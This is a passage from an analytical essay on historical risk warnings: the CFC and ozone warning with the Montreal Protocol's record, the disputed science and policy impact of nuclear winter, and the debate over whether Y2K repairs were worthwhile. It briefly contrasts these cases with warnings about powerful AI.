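- In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing, because the air there has cooled enough for the reactions seen over Antarctica.
- By 2060, sunburning ultraviolet light in northern mid-latitude summers has more than doubled.
- By 2065, 67 percent of the ozone has gone.

In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues looked at a shorter period and found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a brief from a policy institute that promotes the treaty, puts the number of skin cancers avoided in the hundreds of millions.

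CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The United Nations ozone assessment of 2022, which Common Dreams quotes, concluded that compliance with the treaty avoids roughly 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with uncontrolled growth of 3 to 3.5 percent a year. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues estimated that without the treaty, intense ultraviolet light would have stunted plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide, adding a further 0.5 to 1°C by the end of the century.

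These simulations measure the value of regulating CFCs at all, which is much larger than the value of the 1974 warning. Nobody would have gone on increasing production for 80 years while the ozone disappeared. If Molina and Rowland had published nothing, someone else would probably have linked CFCs to ozone loss within a few years, since Stolarski and Cicerone had already described how chlorine destroys ozone and Lovelock had measured CFCs in the atmosphere. Even if no one had, Farman's group would still have found the hole in 1985.

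But they would have found it without a decade of laboratory work on chlorine, a treaty to amend or a suspected cause. As a rough illustration, suppose this had delayed the whole response by ten years. At 3 percent growth, annual production would have been a third higher by the time countries began to cut it, and ten more years of emissions would have entered the air and stayed there for most of a century. Ozone loss would have been deeper, though far less than the 67 percent in the simulation, and many more people would have developed cancer.

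### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

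A single year's ozone hole is poor evidence either way, because its size depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and WMO (2026) ranks it fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But the 2026 hole, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

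Forecasts for recovery have slipped. Scientists track the combined amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. This takes longer to return to its 1980 level than ozone does over most of the world, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* notes that the expected date for the chemicals to return to that level moved from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 one. Some of the 17-year delay came from better calculations of how long the chemicals last, and the rest came from unexpected emissions, including leaks from old equipment and from chemical plants.

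The plants leak because the treaty exempts feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that companies make as raw materials and convert into something else. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. They estimate that if this continues, it will delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected* reports that some of the increase comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs. Solomon, who worked on the study, told MIT that the feedstocks are "a bug in the system". Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025,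 according to the think tank IISD.

### Illegal CFCs and substitutes that warm the climate

The most serious known violation of the treaty involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production after 2010, so emissions should have kept falling. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace around half of the increase, possibly more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap.

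The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 annual global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the increase. The episode probably did little lasting damage to the ozone layer, but only because scientists caught it within a few years.

They could do so because two stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no station nearby. At their November 2026 meeting, countries discussed new stations, particularly for the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. The existing network is also shrinking, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's concern that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

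The response to the warning also created a new problem. Companies replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes how governments meeting in Rwanda that October agreed to use the ozone treaty to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 percent over the following decades. Without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have almost tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and world production and use of HFCs had peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) puts the warming avoided by 2100 at 0.3 to 0.5°C.

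HFCs count against the ozone response, but not heavily. The CFCs they replaced would have warmed the planet more.

### Why the ban succeeded

Scholars disagree about what made the treaty possible. Benedick credited scientists and diplomats who were willing to act before they had proof. In his account, the Antarctic hole played little part in the 1987 talks because nobody had yet explained it and negotiators relied on models of gradual global loss. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole mattered anyway, because the negotiators all knew about it even if they left it off the agenda. In her view, it made forecasts of gradual loss hard to trust and helped the people calling for precaution.

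Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gave more weight to the way scientists reported their findings. Through the 1970s each side could quote experts who supported its position. A large international assessment in the mid-1980s made this much harder. After 1987, panels of engineers, many from the industries involved, kept finding that companies could replace CFCs faster and more cheaply than expected.

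The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), emphasised incentives. He used EPA estimates that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion by doing so. Barrett argued that the trade restrictions then brought in the other countries, because a country outside the treaty would lose its export markets and its suppliers.

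The trade restrictions seem to have mattered, but they were not enough to bring in the two largest developing countries, China and India, which joined only after the 1990 agreement to cover poorer countries' costs of switching. Trade penalties can explain why countries joined the treaty once it existed, but not why the United States wanted one.

In 1986 DuPont and its American competitors dropped their opposition to international limits on CFCs. DuPont had no substitute ready for sale for most uses, although people often say it supported a ban because it had substitutes to sell. It said it could have some in about five years if regulation made the investment worthwhile, so the prospect of a ban helped produce substitutes at least as much as the reverse. DuPont also had other reasons to prefer a treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and American companies feared that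 Congress or the courts would impose limits on them alone, while a treaty would also bind their European rivals.

The small number of producers also made a ban easier, because governments could negotiate with them and check what they made. Five companies made all the CFCs in the United States, and a few more supplied most of Europe. But the industry had been just as concentrated in 1980, when efforts to regulate it further stalled, so its concentration did not cause the ban.

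The order of events suggests that the warning and the ozone hole had different effects. The warning led to the aerosol bans, the research programmes and the talks that produced the Vienna Convention, all before anyone knew about the hole. It did not lead to limits on CFCs in refrigerators, foam or solvents, and by the early 1980s it was losing influence. Once scientists had explained the hole, it probably did the most to turn a 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out. They explained it within about two years because they had spent the previous decade studying what chlorine does to ozone.

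All these explanations also depend on the fact that nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer. A country that thinned it would expose its own people to the same ultraviolet light, so the chemistry was useless to an attacker. The warning also did not make CFCs more attractive to own, whereas a warning about powerful AI may make AI more attractive. Some companies and countries could profit by carrying on while others stopped, but they had that incentive before 1974. In the model above, h was close to zero and p, the chance of serious harm if nobody acted, was close to one. Molina and Rowland could publish the full mechanism, including the individual reactions, and the people best able to use it were other chemists who wanted to check it.

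## Nuclear winter: a warning whose effect on policy is disputed

In late 1983 a group of American scientists warned that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block out the sun for months and starve people in countries that no bomb had hit. They called this nuclear winter. Like the CFC warning, theirs concerned damage to the atmosphere that people could not safely wait to observe. But governments saw no substitute for nuclear weapons comparable to the roll-on deodorants that could replace spray cans.

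### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. Burning buildings, plastics and fuel give off soot, which absorbs sunlight very well. The harm depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but rain hardly ever falls in the stratosphere, so soot there can stay for years. A firestorm, in which a mass of fire sucks in air from all sides, can push smoke most of the way to the stratosphere. Sunlight then heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. Scientists have observed this further rise but still understand it poorly, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review of the research. Once the soot has spread around the world, less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop, and crops fail.

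The idea came partly from ozone research. Paul Crutzen had shown how nitrogen oxides regulate the ozone layer. According to Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked Crutzen to cover the atmosphere in a 1982 issue on nuclear war, at a time when the peace movement was reviving. He and John Birks estimated how much sunlight smoke would block if a million square kilometres of forest burned, and suggested that cities might produce even more smoke, as *Physics Today* recounted. They did not calculate how cold it would get.

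Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan wrote the nuclear winter paper known as TTAPS, after their initials. Sagan, an astronomer, was already famous for the television series *Cosmos*. He, Toon and Pollack had become interested in the subject after a spacecraft reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm and measured how much the dust cooled the surface.

The TTAPS group modelled several dozen possible wars. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons (equal to 5 billion tons of TNT), with a fifth of the explosive power falling on urban or industrial targets. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the magazine *Parade*, reported that in the baseline case sunlight fell to a few percent of normal. Inland temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere dropped to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Sagan expected the cold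 to destroy nearly all the hemisphere's crops and most of the survivors to starve.

The model was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air. It could calculate how light and heat moved up and down, but not how winds would spread the smoke or bring in warmer air from the oceans. The group knew about this limitation, and in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), written for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan mentioned preliminary estimates that air circulation might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent. He left the correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety".

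### Publicity first

Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October 1983, and a two-day public conference in Washington opened the next day. The TTAPS paper did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, drew attention to this order of events. Nearly a hundred scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in April, so the group had not avoided expert criticism. But for almost eight weeks after the article appeared, other researchers had no published calculation to check its claims against.

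Sagan also hired a public relations firm, toured college campuses and appeared on ABC after *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, according to Knoblauch (2014), a historian of Cold War culture. Tens of millions of people heard the warning that night. NASA, where three of the five authors worked, was much more nervous. It let its scientists study nuclear winter but cautioned them not to talk about nuclear war, according to the historian Lawrence Badash's (2009) summary of his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*.

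Critics objected most sharply to the claim about small wars. In one TTAPS case, a thousand small warheads with a total yield of 100 megatons exploded over the centres of a hundred cities. That was less than 1 percent of the world's nuclear firepower, but Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that the cold and dark would be almost as severe as in the 5,000-megaton war. The result depended heavily on how much smoke burning cities were assumed to produce. For the 100-megaton case, the group assumed that 3.3 percent of the burned material would rise as smoke, three times the share they assumed for inner cities in the baseline.

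In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan turned this into a policy. He proposed a rough threshold, between 500 and 2,000 warheads, above which a war could set off the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the ones meant for each other's homelands, so he called for cuts of more than 90 percent. Opponents of such cuts now had a good reason to attack the threshold, which was one of the weakest parts of the science.

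### From winter to autumn

Over the next few years researchers replaced the single column of air with three-dimensional models that included winds, oceans and rain. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published the best-known revision, also in *Foreign Affairs*. They found roughly a third as much cooling as the TTAPS baseline and thought that "nuclear fall" described it better than "nuclear winter". They also saw no sign of a sharp threshold and considered human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely.

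Even a "nuclear autumn" could threaten crops. Sagan had cited an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, and Thompson and Schneider's summer cooling was close to that. An international study by some 300 scientists had concluded in 1985 that smoke could do more damage worldwide than the explosions themselves. Malone writes in *Nuclear Winter* that the United Nations accepted a report on the subject without dissent in 1988. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites the headline the *New York Times* ran when the TTAPS group published its own revision in January 1990, "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Yet models from that period still showed the land cooling by 10 to 20°C after a large war.

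A year later Sagan made a forecast that people could check. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he and others warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests across South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at midday and temperatures under the smoke fell by several degrees, but most of the smoke stayed low and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

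The Kuwait oil fires count against confident predictions that sun-heated soot will rise into the stratosphere. They are weaker evidence about burning cities, because the wells were scattered across oilfields and burned for months, while a firestorm releases its heat within hours. In 2017, by contrast, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and climbed to 23 within two months as the sun heated it.

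### Small wars and the dispute over fuel

Alan Robock, Toon and colleagues reopened the subject in 2007 with modern climate models. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used about a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, little more than one megaton in total, and found that the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C for years and rainfall dropped by 10 percent. In their simulation of a large war between the United States and Russia, the world cooled by 7 to 8°C and rainfall dropped by 45 percent. Summers in farming regions of North America and Eurasia were more than 20°C colder. The 7 to 8°C figure is a global average over land and sea, so it does not compare directly with the −25°C of 1983.

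In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues fed such results into models of crops, fisheries and trade. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, nearly all of hunger. These totals depend on what survivors do as well as the climate, such as whether they eat grain they now feed to animals and whether countries keep exporting food.

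In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated the India–Pakistan war and found no nuclear winter. They used the same climate model as Robock's collaborators, but first calculated how a city would burn. In their simulation no firestorm formed, and most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that a dense South Asian city would have more to burn than the simulated one. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory, also simulated the fires. They found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but it ended sooner than in the simulations by Robock's side.

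The disagreement has therefore moved from the climate to the fires. All these groups expect several million tonnes of soot to cool the Earth if it reaches the stratosphere. They disagree about how much fuel a square kilometre of a modern city contains and how often a nuclear attack would start a firestorm. Experiments could reduce the uncertainty about firestorms a little, but researchers cannot run them at the scale of a city.

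In 2021, Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for an assessment. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), found major uncertainties and missing data at every step from explosion to climate effects, and did not choose a side. It recommended that agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. It did not cover radioactive fallout. At the report's launch, committee members asked researchers to study the whole range of possible outcomes and spend less time on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

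The United Nations is conducting its own study, the first of its kind since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, with Britain, France and Russia voting against. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Its 21 members met in Geneva in September 2026.

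For now, a famine after a large war between the United States and Russia is a serious possibility, supported by most published models. The effect of a small war is much less certain. The idea that 100 megatons would be nearly as bad as 5,000 is no longer accepted.

### Did it change policy?

Statements by two leaders support the view that the warning influenced policy. In an interview on 11 February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), President Reagan said that many reputable scientists now thought a nuclear war would have no winner "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled volcanic eruptions that had brought snow in July, and, as Retro Report shows, he mentioned nuclear winter by name. In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), Gorbachev said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. The two countries'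 arsenals also shrank, from more than 60,000 warheads in 1985 to fewer than 15,000 by 2017, according to *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017). The peak came around 1986, three years after TTAPS.

Reagan's remark is weak evidence that the warning changed policy, because he used the warning to support views he already held. He was answering a question about the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles in flight, and he cited the scientists' warning as a reason to build it. He had announced that plan seven months before the *Parade* article. He had also said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, places that statement among the administration's attempts to answer the peace movement.

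Gorbachev's testimony is stronger because he took office in March 1985, after the findings had spread, and said that they had moved him. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised him, was among the Soviet scientists Sagan thanked for organising independent checks of the work. But Gorbachev was speaking 15 years later as the head of an environmental organisation, in an interview about the environment. When Der Spiegel (2015) asked about his reasons for disarmament, he talked about the dead end in relations with the West, the burden of the arms race on the Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl disaster, any of which could have been reason enough.

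Warhead counts are also inconclusive evidence of the warning's effect on policy. Reagan pointed out in the same interview that the United States already had fewer warheads than in 1967, so the 1986 peak was the end of a Soviet build-up. The largest cuts followed the end of the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed most of the reason for having so many weapons. No treaty adopted Sagan's threshold. Even in 2017 the combined total was several times higher than its upper end, although many of those warheads were in storage or waiting for dismantlement.

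The American government formally responded by keeping its policy of deterrence. Congress held several hearings and ordered the Pentagon to report on the implications of nuclear winter. In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that the effect might be real and concluded that it only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence. The report warned against relaxing deterrence in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders. That month Sagan clashed in Congress with Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reports that Sagan proposed a joint research team with the Soviets and that Perle refused, saying politics tainted Soviet science.

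Sagan had foreseen that people might use the finding to argue for new weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that even if missile defence let through only 5 to 30 percent of attacking warheads, those could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. He also expected calls for small, accurate warheads that would burrow into the ground before exploding and start few fires. Because these would avoid the climatic effects, he thought they would be the perfect weapon for a surprise attack. He considered the possibility that a minor nuclear power might build enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter so that the great powers would take it seriously.

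There is little evidence that the warning caused any of these harms. Warheads were already getting smaller as missiles became more accurate. The president supported missile defence before the public heard of nuclear winter. An attacker learned nothing useful from the science, since the smoke would eventually reach the attacker's own fields. Scouras and colleagues suggest that the American government may have stayed silent about nuclear winter because of a subtler danger. If officials publicised it, an enemy might conclude that they would be too frightened to retaliate, which would weaken deterrence.

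Badash concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but had little effect on policy, because the Reagan administration accepted the finding and claimed that its own arms programme was the way to prevent it. In a 2014 article that Knoblauch reviewed, Paul Rubinson agreed that Congress mostly ignored the warning, but argued that Gorbachev and some other Soviet leaders listened and that dissidents used it to challenge their government. The two accounts are compatible if Badash is right about Washington and Rubinson about Moscow. But most of the evidence about Moscow comes from Gorbachev's later recollections. Nobody has found a dated decision, such as a change in targets or a negotiating position, where someone involved gave nuclear winter as the main reason.

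### The claim that it was Soviet propaganda

Some critics say that the KGB, the Soviet security service, invented nuclear winter to turn Western Europeans against American missiles. The main source is Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000 and whose story the journalist Pete Earley told in *Comrade J* (2008). Tretyakov said that the KGB had spread a false Soviet report about the climatic effects of war to peace groups and to people connected with the journal *Ambio*. He knew of the operation secondhand, and no documents have emerged to confirm it.

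Even if the KGB did circulate such a report, the science did not depend on it. The TTAPS group built on its own work on Mars and volcanoes. The Pentagon paid for much of the later research, and American weapons laboratories ran their own models. Soviet modellers, if anything, borrowed from the Americans. The Pentagon complained in 1985 that the Soviets only repeated American analysis and exploited it for propaganda.

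That complaint was much better founded. The political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress that Soviet sources drew only one policy lesson from nuclear winter, that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He found no public sign that the idea had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. The Soviet authorities also discouraged discussion of it at home. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, demonstrated to publicise the danger and stood trial for "aggravated hooliganism". His prosecution shows that the idea was inconvenient for Soviet leaders too, but it does not disprove Tretyakov's story, because a government can promote an idea abroad while suppressing it at home.

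### What overstatement cost

The campaign brought quick results. Crutzen and Birks published their 1982 paper without any publicity effort, and it led to one set of congressional hearings and little public interest. After TTAPS, Congress held a series of hearings and passed a law requiring the US government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union, the Pentagon produced two reports, and the government funded much of the research that corrected the TTAPS paper.

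It also alienated scientists who might have been allies. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critic's essay, quotes two of them. George Rathjens, an arms control specialist at MIT whom Sagan had thanked for comments on his *Foreign Affairs* article, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". Scouras and colleagues think most of the scientists involved kept out of politics, but conclude that mixing science with disarmament gave officials a ready excuse to ignore the findings.

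The end of the Cold War, which they consider the main cause of the later loss of interest, cannot fully explain it. By their own count, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, several years before the Cold War ended. Publications fell partly because the first round of models had answered the easier questions and partly because budgets were cut. But the decline also came soon after the milder results, when the subject's reputation was at its worst.

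The exaggeration probably did more harm than good, because the publicity did not depend on it. The 5,000-megaton case was frightening enough for *Parade*, and would have been just as frightening with 30 percent less cooling. Sagan could have presented the 100-megaton result as a possibility that needed checking. He did admit to readers that the group might have left out something important, but he also told them that the overall conclusion seemed to be agreed. His proposed cuts would have failed in Washington either way, because the Pentagon objected to giving up deterrence, and better science would not have changed that. The harm was mainly to later researchers. When Robock and Toon returned with stronger models in 2007, Congress held no hearings, and foundations and disarmament groups increasingly paid for the work that governments had once funded.

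## The Y2K bug: disaster averted or false alarm?

Scientists could not test the nuclear winter forecast without a war, but the Y2K warning was about a specific date, 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before then, and people still disagree about whether those repairs are why so little went wrong.

### Subtracting from zero

Early programmers wrote 1965 as 65 because computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. They expected the resulting fault to disappear as owners replaced their machines, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). But many owners kept the old programs.

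Programs often subtract one date from another. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 would calculate 99 − 65 = 34. A year later it would calculate 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on its code, the program might stop, print nonsense, or drop the minus sign and treat the person as 65.

Two-digit years caused errors before 2000 in calculations about later dates. A 30-year mortgage taken out in 1985 ends in 2015, and 15 − 85 gives a term of −70 years. In 1996 a computer blocked delivery of tins of corned beef with a use-by year of 00 because it calculated that they were 96 years out of date, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a video shop whose computer charged a late fee of $91,250, or $2.50 a day for a hundred years.

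The leap year was another problem. Years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is, and the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) warned that some British systems would not recognise 29 February 2000.

Each repair was simple. Programmers could widen the year to four digits, or have the program read 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. The hard part was finding every date. The British bank Abbey National reportedly had 14 million lines of code to check.

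### How the warning grew

Bob Bemer, an American programmer, came across the problem in 1958 while working on genealogical records. He warned about it in print in 1971 and again in 1979, with little effect. The best-known warning was "Doomsday 2000", an article by the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager in the trade magazine *Computerworld* in September 1993. De Jager wrote mainly about business software and the managers who would not pay to fix it.

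Politicians took longer to respond. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by its auditors, the GAO. In Britain, *1997 REVIEW* (Barker, 1997) gave much of the credit for public awareness to Robin Guenier, who ran the campaign group Taskforce 2000. In February 1998, President Bill Clinton created a council to coordinate American repairs, and Prime Minister Tony Blair gave a widely reported speech on the subject the next month.

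By then the warning combined two claims, and the evidence for them was very different. The first was that business software would miscalculate. Programmers could test this by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system, which is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without repairs. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It found that 35 percent needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, told Parliament in January 2000 that the agency paying welfare benefits could not have continued without repairs. She added that the supermarkets Sainsbury and Tesco had said their operations would have collapsed (Hansard 2000). These organisations had an interest in defending their spending, but their claims were consistent with the test results.

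The other claim was that embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and aircraft, would stop working. Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had advised companies on Y2K, cites 1997 research in which about 5 percent of embedded systems failed compliance tests, as did 50 to 80 percent of the more sophisticated ones. Managers at Heathrow told him they would have to close the airport if its lifts failed.

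But a device could fail a compliance test and still do its job. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that "failure" in such equipment often meant incorrect management information but no interruption of service. There was also reason to doubt that many devices relied on the correct date, since changing a battery could reset the clock and a device that needed the right date would already have been breaking down.

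In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000.

Most of the frightening stories about blackouts and falling aircraft depended on the embedded chips. Even well-informed people struggled to predict how bad things might get. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

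### A bill that nobody added up

Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $300 billion to more than $600 billion. The research firm International Data Corporation put it at $320 billion, and a *Newsweek* journalist at $500 billion. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, put it at nearly £400 billion (over $600 billion at the time). The Cooperation Center's figure of $200 billion is lower partly because it covers only private organisations. For the United States alone, estimates ran from about $100 billion to $225 billion.

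The figures vary so much because organisations had no agreed way of counting. Many multiplied their lines of code by a dollar. Others replaced an ageing computer and recorded the whole purchase as a Y2K cost. The US Commerce Department noted that some of the money only brought forward purchases that companies would have made later, so the extra cost of the warning was lower than the totals suggest.

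Government spending is better documented, though much smaller. American federal agencies spent about $8.3 billion. British central government spent about £380 million, plus £350 million in the English health service.

### Countries and firms that did little

The sceptics' best evidence is a natural experiment in which some countries and organisations prepared thoroughly and others barely prepared, yet both groups had few serious problems.

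Italy is the usual example of a country thought to have got away with doing little about Y2K. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. In November, Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The United States and Australia planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly did so. Nothing happened to justify these precautions. The Conversation names Russia and South Korea as other countries that people thought had escaped problems despite doing little.

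These countries did not escape completely, according to the Senate committee's list of reported problems. Computers failed in the courthouses of Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data. A boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat. In South Korea, an apartment building lost its heating and a court issued summonses dated 1900. The committee did not verify the reports or establish that Y2K caused every problem. As reported, the problems caused short-lived trouble for particular people rather than an economic crisis.

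*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) made the most careful case that the response was excessive. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in 1999 that the danger was overstated. He accepted that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks, as organisations do with most software bugs. He thought most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

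Besides Italy, Quiggin pointed to small businesses and schools that had made no repairs and reopened in January with few problems. He also argued that officials could have foreseen this. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial years. That implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

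That conclusion is too hasty, because many organisations had repaired their accounting software before the new financial year, so a quiet 1999 was partly a result of the repairs. It was also little guide to systems that would not encounter the new date until January. But it was good evidence against a general collapse, and people should have responded by cutting back the less important checks. Guenier, who defended the programme, knew of no major organisation that had scaled down its project as it learned more.

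Quiggin argues that hardly anyone had a reason to object. A manager who argued for waiting would get little thanks for saving money and much blame if something broke, while one who overspent could credit the repairs for the lack of trouble. Fear of lawsuits strengthened these incentives in English-speaking countries, where the largest campaigns took place, and most of all in the United States.

### How well the replies hold up

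Defenders of the repairs say that those who did little benefited from the work of others, and this explains much of why they fared well. In 1996, fixing a line of business code cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce, but automated tools brought it down to a few cents. British Telecommunications told foreign telephone companies which equipment needed attention, so they could skip most of the testing. Late starters also learned from others that few embedded devices posed a serious risk.

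Quiggin answers that Australia should then have waited and copied Italy, but Italy could wait only because other countries had not. Repairs made elsewhere also did not protect people who ignored the fixes on offer. Some American shops never installed a free upgrade to their card payment software and charged customers twice, which was only an annoyance.

Another reply is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. This is reasonable for very poor countries, and Guenier adds that people in Russia and eastern Europe were more used to coping when things went wrong. But it doesn't fit Italy well, where computers were everywhere. The Cooperation Center adjusted each country's spending for its number of automated systems, and the results still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so having fewer computers cannot explain the difference. Countries with many old systems should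 also have had more trouble per computer.

Unrecorded late repairs are a better explanation. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first UN meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and the American coordinator, John Koskinen, thought half of them were unsure why they had come. By the second meeting, six months later, nearly all the countries attending had started a serious national effort. The Senate committee concluded that outsiders had underestimated how much work took place in the last two months of 1999. Some fixes were crude, such as setting a computer's clock back to an earlier year, but they worked for a while. Multinational companies also repaired their foreign offices' systems and pressed local suppliers to repair theirs.

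The evidence that Italy "did little" is mostly about its government and public, and its large companies may have done much more. If so, the natural experiment is much weaker, because many of the systems counted as unrepaired had received some repairs. This would not explain the outcomes at small firms and schools whose systems nobody had repaired.

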